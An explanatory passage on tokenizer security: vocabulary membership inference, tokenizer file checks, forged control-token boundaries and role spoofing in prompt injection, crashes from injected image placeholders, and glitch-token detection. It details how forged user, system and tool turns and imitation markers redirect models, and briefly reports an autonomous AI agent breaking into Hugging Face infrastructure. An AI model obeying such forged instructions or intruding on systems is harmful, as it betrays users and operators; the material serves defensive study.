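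The main measure of accuracy, AUC, is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen site from the source text a higher score than a randomly chosen site from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The new test's AUC rose from 0.750 with a vocabulary of 80,000 entries to 0.875 with 200,000, probably because a larger vocabulary includes more rare strings. The table compares the new test with the five earlier ones at 200,000 entries. The last column shows how many sites from the source text each test found when it wrongly flagged 1% of the other sites.

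| Test | Evidence used | Shadow tokenizers | AUC | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge similarity | Order of the merges | 96 | 0.495 | 0.9% |
| Compression rate | How few tokens the site's text needs | 0 | 0.509 | 0.8% |
| Naive Bayes (best version) | Likely origin of late-merged tokens | 0 | 0.572 | 10.7% |
| Frequency estimation | Rare tokens found mostly on the site | 1 | 0.740 | 27.9% |
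| Vocabulary overlap | Distinctive tokens shared with shadow vocabularies | 96 | 0.771 | 34.6% |
| Jain and colleagues | Share of rare tokens in the site's text | Up to 20 | 0.875 | 36.8% |

Merge order was useless, as the threshold model predicts, because it depends mostly on the source text as a whole. The new test's advantage is much smaller in the last column than in AUC. With 80,000 entries, the new test found fewer members (23.5%) than vocabulary overlap did (26.8%).

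These error rates are too high for the test to prove much on its own. If 100 of 10,000 tested websites were in the source text, the best test in the table would correctly flag about 37 sites and wrongly flag 99. Larger sites are easier to identify. Vocabulary overlap had an AUC of 0.882 for sites with 800 to 1,200 pages and 0.747 for sites with fewer than 400.

A developer can reduce the leak by deleting rare tokens, but a large reduction requires deleting much of the vocabulary. When Jain and colleagues removed tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times, an attacker who adapted to the change still reached an AUC of about 0.76. Raising the cutoff to 256 lowered the AUC to 0.59 but removed about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens. When they deleted only the most revealing tokens, the affected sites split into unusually many fragments, which an attacker could use as evidence instead.

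The researchers got all these results from tokenizers they had trained on one collection of English text. The attacker also needs similar text and knowledge of how the developer trained the tokenizer. Even a correct result applies only to the text used to train the tokenizer, which can differ from the text used to train the model.

### The case of gpt-oss

This difference matters for gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI describes their training data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. Their vocabulary has 201,088 entries and extends the older one OpenAI used for GPT-4o. It includes long Chinese phrases from lottery, gambling and pornography websites. Such phrases must have been common in the text used to build the vocabulary, but that doesn't show that gpt-oss was trained on them.

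The models' behaviour gives more direct evidence. In 2025 one researcher asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate about 50 of these phrases, four times each. The models translated some correctly every time and never translated others correctly. A correct translation suggests that the phrase occurred in the model's own training data, since the phrase's row in E_in would otherwise contain little useful information.

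The phrases that models recognised also tended to have more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site (correlation 0.448). GitHub hosts some spam pages with these phrases, but also lists of phrases for content filters to block. OpenAI may have picked up some of the phrases from those lists.

### Checking the file before use

The shop can run several checks before it accepts a tokenizer file, and each has gaps.

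| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | A new upload under the same name | Edits to the shop's own copy |
| Cryptographic hash | Any change since someone recorded the hash | Anything already wrong at that point |
| Signature | A file that the signer did not approve | A malicious signer or a stolen signing key |
| Round-trip test | Text that comes back altered | Swapped IDs; missing merge rules |
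| Comparison with the official file | Exactly which entries and rules differ | Faults in the official file |

Pinning means requesting one exact revision instead of the newest one. A hash is a short value computed from every byte of a file, so even a one-character edit changes it. Verma and Zhang recommend hashing all the tokenizer files and checking the hashes each time the model loads. NVIDIA also advises checking at runtime, because an attacker could alter the file after download or redirect the software to a different folder. With GGUF, the hash must cover the whole model file.

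The expected hash should come from a different place than the file, or one intruder could replace both. OpenAI's tokenizer library, for example, stores the expected hashes in its code and downloads the vocabulary from a separate server. Download sites can be compromised. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the model-sharing site's infrastructure in July 2026. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

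In a round-trip test, the shop encodes some text, decodes the IDs and checks that the same text comes back. NVIDIA's edit fails this test because "deny" and "allow" cannot both come back unchanged. A clean swap of two IDs passes unless one of the two steps uses a trusted copy of the file. Logged prompts need the same precaution. The test should compare normalised text to ignore harmless differences.

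None of these comparisons helps if the file was malicious when its publisher first released it, because the malicious copy then has a valid hash and signature. The shop has to examine the contents, starting with vocabulary entries that contain complete web addresses or commands. It can also count the tokens in sample sentences in each language and compare the totals with those from another tokenizer of similar size.

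Simple questions can reveal swapped IDs. If the IDs for "3" and "9" are swapped, the assistant will answer "10" when asked for 3 plus 1. Nobody can test all 248,077 tokens this way, so a shop that later gives its assistant tools should also check every decoded tool call against a list of permitted actions and destinations.

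## Marking who is speaking, and forged boundaries

The chat template wraps each message in control tokens and adds a word for its role: system, user, assistant or tool. Tool messages hold the results from outside software the model uses. Formats differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base model, according to *Chat templates* in Hugging Face's documentation.

For the kettle question, the template produces the following sequence, in this order.

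| Piece | Who wrote it | Kind of token |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a turn | Template | Control |
| The word "system" | Template | Ordinary |
| Rules for the assistant | Shop | Ordinary |
| Marker that closes the turn | Template | Control |
| Marker that opens a turn | Template | Control |
| The word "user" | Template | Ordinary |
| Returns policy | Shop | Ordinary |
| Comments under the policy | Strangers | Ordinary |
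| The kettle question | Customer | Ordinary |
| Marker that closes the turn | Template | Control |
| Marker that opens a turn | Template | Control |
| The word "assistant" | Template | Ordinary |

The network still receives one flat list of token IDs. A control token in that list marks a boundary only because the model learned in training to treat it as one. The template also marks turns, but not who wrote the text within them. The shop's policy, the strangers' comments and the customer's question all share one user turn.

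A model could keep track of speakers with a simple rule: find the most recent control token and read the role that follows it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a two-layer transformer can do this. But other clues work almost as well on ordinary training data, where short requests usually come from users and structured data usually comes from tools, so training gives the model little reason to prefer the rule.

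### How typed text becomes a control token

Every control token also has a written form, usually a short string in angle or square brackets. The tokenizer looks for these strings before it applies any merge rules, and replaces each one with its reserved ID wherever it occurs. A stranger who types the right strings into a comment can therefore end the customer's turn and start a new one that appears to come from the shop. These strings are public for any open-weight model.

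In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared this to SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. Willison (2024) relayed the warning to web developers in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*.

Two years later, *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public site and tested the 256 with a chat template and a loadable tokenizer. The tests put control strings into a user message, alone, inside sentences and in several Unicode forms. All 256 tokenizers still turned some of this text into control tokens.

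The usual advice is to turn on split_special_tokens, an option that makes the tokenizer break control strings into ordinary pieces. Developers have to apply it only to the messages, because it would also break up the template's own markers. With the option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers still produced control tokens from user text. This happened with 84.7% of Qwen's tokenizers and none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

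The option fails because it covers only tokens that the publisher has registered as "special". Publishers often register the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning as ordinary additions to the vocabulary, probably because decoding software normally drops special tokens from the output, where the program that carries out a tool call has to find the markers. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shop's model, six of the eight control tokens in the template lack the "special" label. A second audit, *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), found the same gap for tool markers in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations.

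### Nameless tokenisation

Yang and colleagues propose a fix that removes the written forms altogether. A control token keeps its ID and its row in E_in, but no string leads to it. The method has four steps:

1. Copy the tokenizer and empty the table that maps control strings to reserved IDs. The copy has the same merge rules and vocabulary as before.
2. Run the chat template with a placeholder in place of each message. The messages are not there yet, so every control string in the result must come from the template.
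3. Cut the result at those control strings and write their IDs directly into the sequence.
4. Put the messages back and encode everything between the cuts with the copied tokenizer, in the longest stretches possible, so that ordinary text splits exactly as it did before.

If $C$ is the set of control IDs and $E_c(t)$ is the set of IDs that the copied tokenizer produces for a text $t$, then

$$E_c(t) \cap C = \varnothing \quad \text{for every text } t$$

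Under nameless tokenisation, no string can produce a control ID, because the only route from one to the other was the table, which is now empty. Nobody has to list the strings an attacker might try. Yang and colleagues also tested this with 16,415 altered control strings. With the shop's model, 18.3% of them still produced a control token when split_special_tokens was on, and none did under nameless tokenisation. The guarantee does not cover services that accept token IDs from the caller.

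The method barely affects accuracy on normal text. Every attack-free prompt in the tests had the same IDs as before, and average accuracy was 88.9% with the method and 89.1% without it, a difference that comes from random variation in one model.

### Appearance and ID

A forged boundary can influence a model in two ways, through its ID and through its appearance as text. Nameless tokenisation removes only the ID. To measure the influence of the text, Yang and colleagues gave five models 296 short tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and hid in the text an instruction to reply with a fixed code instead.

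They compared nameless tokenisation with three simpler defences. Deleting removes control strings from messages, masking replaces them with a neutral placeholder, and escaping swaps their characters for full-width look-alikes. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, and its last row shows how often the models correctly handled harmless requests about text containing control strings, such as a request to copy a log file.

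| | No defence | Deleting | Masking | Escaping | Nameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction without a boundary | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled boundary | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |
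| Harmless requests handled correctly | 8.5% | 2.2% | 23.0% | 24.1% | 59.9% |

For a forged user turn, the appearance of a boundary raises success by 30.4 points, from 62.4% to 92.8%, and the ID adds only another 7.1 points. Even a misspelled boundary that contains no control token succeeds 93.0% of the time. The size of each effect depends on the instruction. With a second instruction, phrased as a verification request, the attack already worked 85% of the time without any boundary, so neither the appearance nor the ID could add much.

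Forged tool results depend far more on the ID. The averages cover the two models whose templates have a tool role. Nearly all of the drop comes from the shop's model, where the success rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%.

Under nameless tokenisation, forged system turns became more successful on average. When the markers lose their IDs, the forged text no longer forms a separate turn, so the instruction ends up inside the user turn that the model is answering. Llama-3.1-8B then followed the instruction 90.9% of the time, up from 25.7%. The shop's model followed it less often, down from 100% to 71.3%. In a smaller test closer to the shop's situation, the same model obeyed all 24 retrieved documents that opened their own system turn, but only one under nameless tokenisation.

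The ID matters more when something else in the prompt discourages the model from following injected instructions. When the system message also described the user message as data and told the model to ignore instructions in it, Llama-3.1-8B followed a plain injected instruction only 4.1% of the time. A forged user turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time, and removing the IDs cut that rate to 50.0%. This addition to the system message had no effect on gpt-oss-20b.

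Zhan and colleagues found a similarly large effect in models that use tools. They hid instructions in tool results and counted how often the model called the attacker's tool. The two versions of each prompt had identical text and differed only in the IDs of the forged markers. Breaking a marker into ordinary pieces adds tokens, which might itself affect the model, so they added the same number of tokens elsewhere in the comparison prompts. Removing the control IDs lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B.

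Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. The control ID made a difference of 0.3 points with a bare task instruction, 48.3 with the defensive sentence and 58.2 for harmful tool calls. The attacks differed, but the results suggest that removing control IDs helps most when added to other defences.

On Qwen3-8B, the ID made a difference of at most 8 points. This model reasons before it acts, and its reasoning seems to recover the forged turn from the text. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the difference grew to 50 points. The shop's model also reasons by default.

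They then changed only the vector at each marker's position. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack stayed at nearly full strength when they substituted the vector of another control token or of the most similar ordinary token. An attacker can therefore look for ordinary tokens whose vectors resemble a control token's. When Zhan and colleagues searched for alternative spellings of the markers, the best ones came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the original attack on four models, although none contained a control ID.

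### Imitating a speaker without control tokens

Companies that host their own models can keep control IDs out of user text, but text that imitates the markers still works on those models. Edelman and colleagues placed imitation markers and a request written in a user's style inside tool results. In their own test tasks, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%) carried out the request more than 95% of the time. On a harder benchmark that includes obviously malicious requests, Claude Opus 5 refused many of the injected requests, but it complied with them about as often (29.7%) as with the same requests from a real user (28.6%).

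Some researchers think style matters more than markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrote user messages containing passages that imitated a model's own reasoning. Models then answered harmful requests 61% of the time. When another model rephrased the passages to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the rate fell to 10%.

Zhan and colleagues changed the outcome without changing a word, so style cannot be the whole explanation. Edelman and colleagues found that different models use different mixtures of clues. They asked models which speaker had written a given passage, and tried to mislead them either with the content or with fake markers around random web text. Fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but content hardly ever did. Content fooled GPT-5.4 more often.

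### What other defences cost

Deleting or masking control strings protects against forged user turns better than nameless tokenisation does, but damages the text. This would rarely affect a shop that sells kettles, but it might affect a service that helps programmers, because its users paste in logs and code that contain these strings. Even without a defence, the models handled only 8.5% of requests involving such text, because copying a control string exactly makes a model produce the token that ends its own turn. Oddly, masking also raised the success rate of forged tool results on Ministral-3-8B from zero to 76.7%.

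Escaping has to come after normalisation, because NFKC would otherwise restore the control strings. HTML escaping rewrites angle brackets but not the square brackets that some models use in their markers. Web developers may nevertheless assume that their templating software already takes care of escaping. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tests this assumption for Handlebars, a common templating tool that escapes HTML by default.

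A developer can also train the model to separate instructions from data. In one approach, the instruction hierarchy, the model learns to rank system text above user text and user text above tool results. Two others, ISE and ASIDE, change the vectors that represent tokens. ISE adds a vector for the role to every token, and ASIDE represents the same token differently in instructions and in data. Yang and colleagues tested published models that shared a base model and differed only in the method of separation.

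| | No separation | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Misspelled boundary | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Forged user turn | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Forged system turn | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped nearly every attack but lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. ISE lowered accuracy much less but stopped fewer attacks. Adding nameless tokenisation to ISE cut forged user turns to 2.0% but raised forged system turns to 63.2%, so the two defences can work against each other.

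Training against one kind of imitation may not help with another. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, but it stayed vulnerable to fake versions of Qwen's own markers. A second copy, trained against fake markers, gained no resistance to misleading content.

They had more success with a detector. The server always has a record of each token's true source, so it only needs to estimate which role the model has assigned to the token. It can do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal vectors. If the probe classifies part of a tool result as user text, the server raises an alarm. Probes trained on conversations made of random tokens separated clean text from forgeries almost perfectly, and did better than probes trained on real attacks. The shop could use such a probe because it runs the model itself. The probe would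 miss injected instructions that do not imitate another speaker.

### Control tokens that crash the server

Models that accept images use control tokens as placeholders to show where an image belongs. *Token Injection*, presented by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the security conference Black Hat Europe 2025, describes attacks that put such a placeholder in a text message without attaching an image.

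vLLM, a popular program for running models on a server, counts the placeholders and then looks up each image's dimensions in a list. Because the list is empty, the lookup fails, and the error can shut down the process that runs the model. In NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, one request left the server's records inconsistent and a second crashed the process on the GPU. Ollama tried to read memory outside the permitted range and crashed.

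All three programs assumed that every placeholder came with an image. They should have checked this before using the data, whatever the tokenizer did. Ding and colleagues also used an automated black-box test to look for ways to read or alter other users' conversations through the same route, and found none.

They had reported the faults in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had fixed their hosted services. The developers of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's serving software had not responded, and MLX's developers did not consider the fault a vulnerability. The slides list vLLM as fixed, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), a public security advisory, lists versions 0.6.1 to 0.19.1 as affected and 0.20.0 as the first safe one. The advisory first appeared on 5 May 2026, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026).

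The shop's model accepts images and video, so if the shop runs an older version of vLLM, it should assume that one text message from any customer could stop the assistant. Updating vLLM fixes the known fault. Nameless tokenisation should block all attacks of this kind, because typed text could no longer produce a placeholder. The split_special_tokens option might also help, but Ding and colleagues found that practically no open model ships with it on, and that serving software would not start when they enabled it.

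### When Claude Opus 5 continued the user's turn

A model can also get a boundary wrong when nobody has forged one. In July 2026, users found that one short message made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 continue the user's message instead of replying. The message mentioned material that was supposed to follow, but none did.

The person who started the forum thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text* first suspected that other users' prompts were leaking, but then concluded that the model was continuing an unfinished prompt, as a base model would. When asked about the invented text, Opus 5 attributed it to the user. Another person got the behaviour about 70% of the time with a modified message. A second failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the programming interface, and a third reported that it no longer happened on the website.

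*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites Opus 5 as a current example of the glitch-token problem. A glitch token is a single vocabulary entry that makes a model misbehave, usually because the entry was rare in the training data. But the message contained only common words and punctuation, and nobody in the thread traced the behaviour to a faulty token. One reply attributed the behaviour to confusion over roles.

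Tests of a related trigger support that explanation. In *I sent Claude Opus 5 …*, a blogger named Austin describes about 1,370 calls, which Claude ran and a rival company's model reviewed. Many contained only a formatting mark used for dividers or headings. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 often responded with a whole story or essay. Several different marks had this effect, but the HTML code for the same dividing line did not, so a single bad token is probably not the cause.

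Austin also tested whether text from Anthropic's template was leaking into the replies. He sent the beginning of a file header, ending with a complete word. Opus 5 extended that word into longer ones that suited the header, which fixed template text could not have done. The model was continuing the user's turn as if it were an unfinished document. In two other runs it made the opposite mistake, writing a user's message in its own reply and then answering it.

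None of 24 trials produced an invented document when the system prompt described a chat with a user, compared with 9 of 12 when it had only a generic line about being a helpful assistant. The shop's system prompt should therefore state that the assistant is talking to customers through a chat window. This may not stop every variant, since the original message worked for some people on Anthropic's website, which has its own detailed system prompt.

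## Why glitch tokens exist and how to find them

A faulty token probably didn't cause Claude Opus 5's mistake, but faulty tokens do cause other failures. In early 2023, when users asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". The string, including the leading space, was a single token in the model's vocabulary, and the model had learned almost nothing about it.

### The discovery

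Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the token by accident. They were looking for prompts that would make GPT-2 and similar models produce a chosen word, using a search that worked on token vectors. To see how the vectors were arranged, they ran k-means clustering, which sorts points into groups and computes each group's centre. They then looked up the token nearest to each centre, expecting a typical member of the group. The same few odd strings kept appearing, including " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and they rarely belonged to the group whose centre they were nearest to.

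In GPT-J, an open model that reuses GPT-2's vocabulary, the vectors for many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 vectors. In the largest version of GPT-2, however, they tended to be as far from the average as possible, so distance from the average is not a reliable test.

Rumbelow and Watkins next asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat the strings, with random sampling turned off. Its replies included evasions, unrelated words, wrong spellings and insults. They then made a similar request for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-3 failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT also failed on 374 of those. They called about 133 of the 374 "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT repeated the confused token "bsite" as "website". They set the confused tokens aside, but some later studies count such tokens as glitches.

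SolidGoldMagikarp is the username of a Reddit member who posted in r/counting, a forum where people count upwards. Its most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, nearly all just a number. According to readers who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, these members' usernames were so frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer that BPE merged them into single tokens. OpenAI then probably filtered out such comments before it trained the model. Another reader found the same usernames in the code of a bot that updates the forum's leaderboard, so they may have come from there instead.

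A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), traced other glitch tokens to an online shop's product fields, computer games' log files and a Japanese mobile game. Three of them apparently came from an ice-cream chain's promotion inside the mobile game.

*A new class of glitch tokens* questions whether OpenAI filtered out most of these strings. It reports a search of OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text, that found a likely source for almost every one. Under either account, the model learns little about these tokens because it sees them a handful of times at most.

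### How untrained tokens get into a vocabulary

The main cause of glitch tokens is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) counted severely under-trained tokens in models that share tokenizers. The five models below each have about 50,000 vocabulary entries.

| Model | Tokenizer | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
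|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from the model's training data | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

The models differ in other ways too, but models that borrow a tokenizer consistently have more under-trained tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. Whether a token is a glitch therefore depends on the model as well as the string.

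A single unusual document can be enough to create such tokens, because BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents contain it. In the tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a family of programming models, Land and Bartolo found one file of word-game solutions that put several Swiss German words into the vocabulary. Careless text processing can also create such tokens. The vocabulary of Yi 9B, a Chinese company's model, includes "nConsequently", probably because someone's software turned line breaks into the letter "n".

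Leftover merge fragments, like "es" in the toy vocabulary, are another cause. GPT-2's vocabulary has real examples, and *A new class of glitch tokens* points out that you can recognize them by their IDs. BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, most frequent first. " TheNitrome" has ID 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" has 42,090, so the two strings were almost equally frequent, which means the shorter one hardly ever occurred without "Fan".

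A token can be a fragment of a longer token even when their IDs are far apart. " practition" has ID 17,629, while " practitioners" has ID 24,068 and " practitioner" has ID 32,110. BPE created the fragment much earlier than either word because its count was the sum of their counts. It occurs on its own only 13 times in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings or where a line break splits the word.

Some entries could never appear in ordinary text. Thirteen of the 256 byte values do not occur in valid UTF-8, but many tokenizers include tokens for them. Developers also reserve entries for later use or to pad a table, like the 243 padding rows in Qwen3.8-27B. Configuration errors add more. Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models that the developers had added by hand but the tokenizer never produced. Customers cannot enter any of these tokens by typing, but someone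 who can submit token IDs directly could.

Some models have clearly been trained on reserved placeholder tokens that should never occur in text, probably because programming guides about language models mention these tokens and the tokenizer converts them to their reserved IDs.

### What training does to an unused row

An under-trained token leaves traces in both of the model's tables, which makes it possible to find candidates without asking the model anything.

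In the output table E_out, every row changes at every training step, even if its token never occurs. Suppose the model has computed the final vector $h$ at some position and given token $i$ the probability $p_i$. In its simplest form, the training step changes that token's row $e_i$ by

$$\Delta e_i = \eta\,(t_i - p_i)\,h$$

Here $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the step size, and $t_i$ is 1 if token $i$ came next and 0 if it did not. When the token did come next, the bracket is positive and the row moves towards $h$. For a token that never occurs, $t_i$ is always 0, so every step pushes its row away from $h$. Training pushes all unused rows away from the same vectors, so they end up pointing in roughly the same direction, opposite to the average $h$. This gives these tokens very negative logits and so almost no chance of being chosen.

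In the input table E_in, by contrast, an unused token's row gets no correction, because the model only looks up the rows of tokens that are in the text. Many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. If it shrinks a row by 0.01% per step and nothing else changes the row, less than 1% of the row's original length remains after 50,000 steps. Without weight decay, the row keeps its random starting value, which is usually small.

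In a tied table, the push from the output side dominates, so a short row is no longer a sign of an unused token.

### Land and Bartolo's test

Land and Bartolo used these traces to build a three-step method. They first decode every token and re-encode the result. If this does not return the original ID, no text can produce the token, so they list it separately. They also set aside tokens that contain only part of a character, because these are hard to put in a prompt.

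They then rank the remaining tokens. If the tables are separate, they use the length of each row in E_in, and the shortest rows are the most suspicious. If the table is tied, they compare each row with rows that are certainly unused, such as padding or impossible bytes. The average of those known rows is the reference $u$, and the cosine distance between it and row $e_i$ is

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}$$

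The distance depends only on direction. It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the vectors have two entries and the reference is (-1, 0). The row (-0.9, 0.1) has a dot product of 0.9 with the reference and a length of about 0.9055, so its distance is 1 - 0.9/0.9055, or about 0.006, and its token is almost certainly unused. The row (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of -0.6 and a length of 1, so its distance is 1.6, and its token has clearly had some training.

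The ranking has no natural cutoff, so in the last step Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens on the model. They use three prompts that make repetition as easy as possible. One contains about 20 identical examples of a device that echoes its input, one has an assistant explaining what a phrase means, and one repeats the token many times. The model generates three tokens after each prompt. If the candidate's probability stays below 1% at every one of these positions, they count it as confirmed.

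The developers of OLMo v1.7 shared their token counts, so the ranking could be checked against real training data. Across the whole range of frequencies, rarer tokens had shorter rows in E_in and lay closer to the reference in E_out. Running the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. The top 2% of the ranking (993 tokens) included 175 of these, so testing only that 2% would find 92% of the under-trained tokens.

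In most of the models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was confirmed as glitch tokens. Newer models may differ. The method tests only 2% of the vocabulary, so it can undercount, which may matter for Qwen models in particular. In Qwen1.5 32B, an ancestor of the shop's model, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested were confirmed, so there were probably more just below the cutoff.

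The test has other weaknesses. A control token that only opens prompts will fail it, because the model has learned never to write that token. Foreign words can also fail, because some models translate them into English instead of repeating them. The ranking by row length depends on how the developer applied weight decay, which few developers publish. An early version of OLMo applied no weight decay to its tables, and its unused tokens were visible only in E_out.

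Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's tables, but they can get a list of suspect tokens from open models with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo put such strings in a short program as passwords and asked the models to reformat the code without changing the passwords. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o got many of the passwords wrong.

### Other ways to search

GlitchHunter also relies on the positions of the rows in E_in. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the tool, reports that glitch tokens tend to lie close together there. GlitchHunter links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into clusters. It tests 5% of each cluster on the model, discards clusters where no tested token fails, and repeats the process on the remaining tokens until a round discards no clusters.

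This took an average of 73 minutes across eight models, compared with 365 minutes for testing every token. Over 99% of the tokens it reported were real glitch tokens by Li and colleagues' own test, but it found only 63% of all glitch tokens, ranging from 45% to 80% depending on the model. A method that looks for dense groups will tend to miss glitch tokens that lie among normal ones.

*GlitchProber* (2024) examines the model's internal activity instead of its tables. It runs a sample of tokens through the model, records the attention patterns and the state of the feed-forward networks, and trains a simple classifier on these to recognise glitch tokens. The classifier then screens the rest of the vocabulary. The method took 40% less time than earlier ones.

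*GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for tokens that make the model uncertain about what comes next, because a glitch token in the prompt tends to spread the model's probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy measures this spread. It is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 2 bits if four tokens have 25% each. GlitchMiner computes how a small change to a token's vector would raise the entropy, then tests nearby tokens in that direction. This search could miss a token that the model misreads with confidence, as ChatGPT did when it reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute".

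*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents GlitchQuiz, a test that uses only the model's replies. It asks the model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. The paper reports that GlitchQuiz detects more glitch tokens than earlier methods, but adding spelling and counting questions will flag more tokens whether or not they are under-trained.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main gap |
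|---|---|---|---|
| Row length or direction, then prompts | Both tables and output probabilities | Low: prompts for 2% of tokens | Anything outside the top 2%; unusual weight decay |
| GlitchHunter | Input table and replies | About a fifth of a full scan | Over a third of glitch tokens |
| GlitchProber | Internal activity | 40% less time than earlier methods | Failures unlike those in its sample |
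| GlitchMiner | All the weights, to compute gradients | Depends on how many tokens it tests | Confident mistakes |
| GlitchQuiz | Replies and a list of tokens | High: three questions for every token | Cannot separate under-training from other weaknesses |

GlitchQuiz is the only one of the five methods that works through an ordinary chat interface. A text attacker could still use the methods that need less compute on a downloaded copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

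### Why the counts disagree

GlitchPatch (Tang et al., October 2026) reports GlitchQuiz results for ten models and counts a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By that standard, the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary ranges from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral-7B, more than ten times the usual rate found by Land and Bartolo. They confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, while GlitchQuiz flags 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

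Part of the difference comes from the spelling and counting tasks. In a sensitivity analysis, Tang and colleagues recounted the same results under narrower definitions. The table shows the recounted figures for the shop's model next to the earlier counts.

| What counts as a failure | Model | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% in prompts that make repetition easy | OLMo v1.7 7B, full scan | 191 | 0.4% |
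| GPT-3 and ChatGPT both fail to repeat the token | GPT-3 and ChatGPT | 374 | 0.7% |
| Repetition is not exact | Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 | 6.8% |
| Repetition or spelling is wrong | Qwen3.8-27B | 23,706 | 9.5% |
| Repetition, spelling or character count is wrong | Qwen3.8-27B | 29,451 | 11.9% |

Dropping the two tasks about characters removes 43% of the flagged tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. Across all ten models, 6.8% to 9.6% of the vocabulary still fails the repetition task alone, so the choice of tasks cannot explain the whole difference.

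The rest probably comes from how strictly each study scores repetition. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a similar one 40%. GlitchQuiz takes the most probable token and compares the reply byte by byte, so the model fails. In Land and Bartolo's test it passes easily, because 30% is far above the 1% threshold. Their prompts also contain many copies of the token, while GlitchQuiz gives one plain instruction. A fragment such as "bsite" is likely to fail only under the stricter scoring. GlitchQuiz also covers partial characters and padding rows, which Land and Bartolo leave out. The 243 padding rows, however, could account for less than 1% of the tokens flagged in Qwen3.8-27B.

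It is less clear how many of the spelling and counting failures are due to under-training. A subword model has to learn each token's spelling indirectly, and the CUTE results show that these models make mistakes with ordinary words too.

Comparing large and small models that share a vocabulary helps to separate the two explanations. The calculation below uses Tang and colleagues' counts.

| Models | Tokens that fail repetition | Tokens that fail only spelling or counting |
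|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 10,293 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 (14% fewer) | 5,829 (43% fewer) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 24,823 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 (7% fewer) | 14,305 (42% fewer) |

Spelling and counting failures fall steeply in the larger model of each pair, while repetition failures fall much less. This suggests that most spelling and counting failures don't come from tokens missing from the training text, because a larger model should fail on those tokens nearly as often. The comparison is not conclusive, because a larger model may also learn more from a few examples, and the two models in each pair may have different training data.

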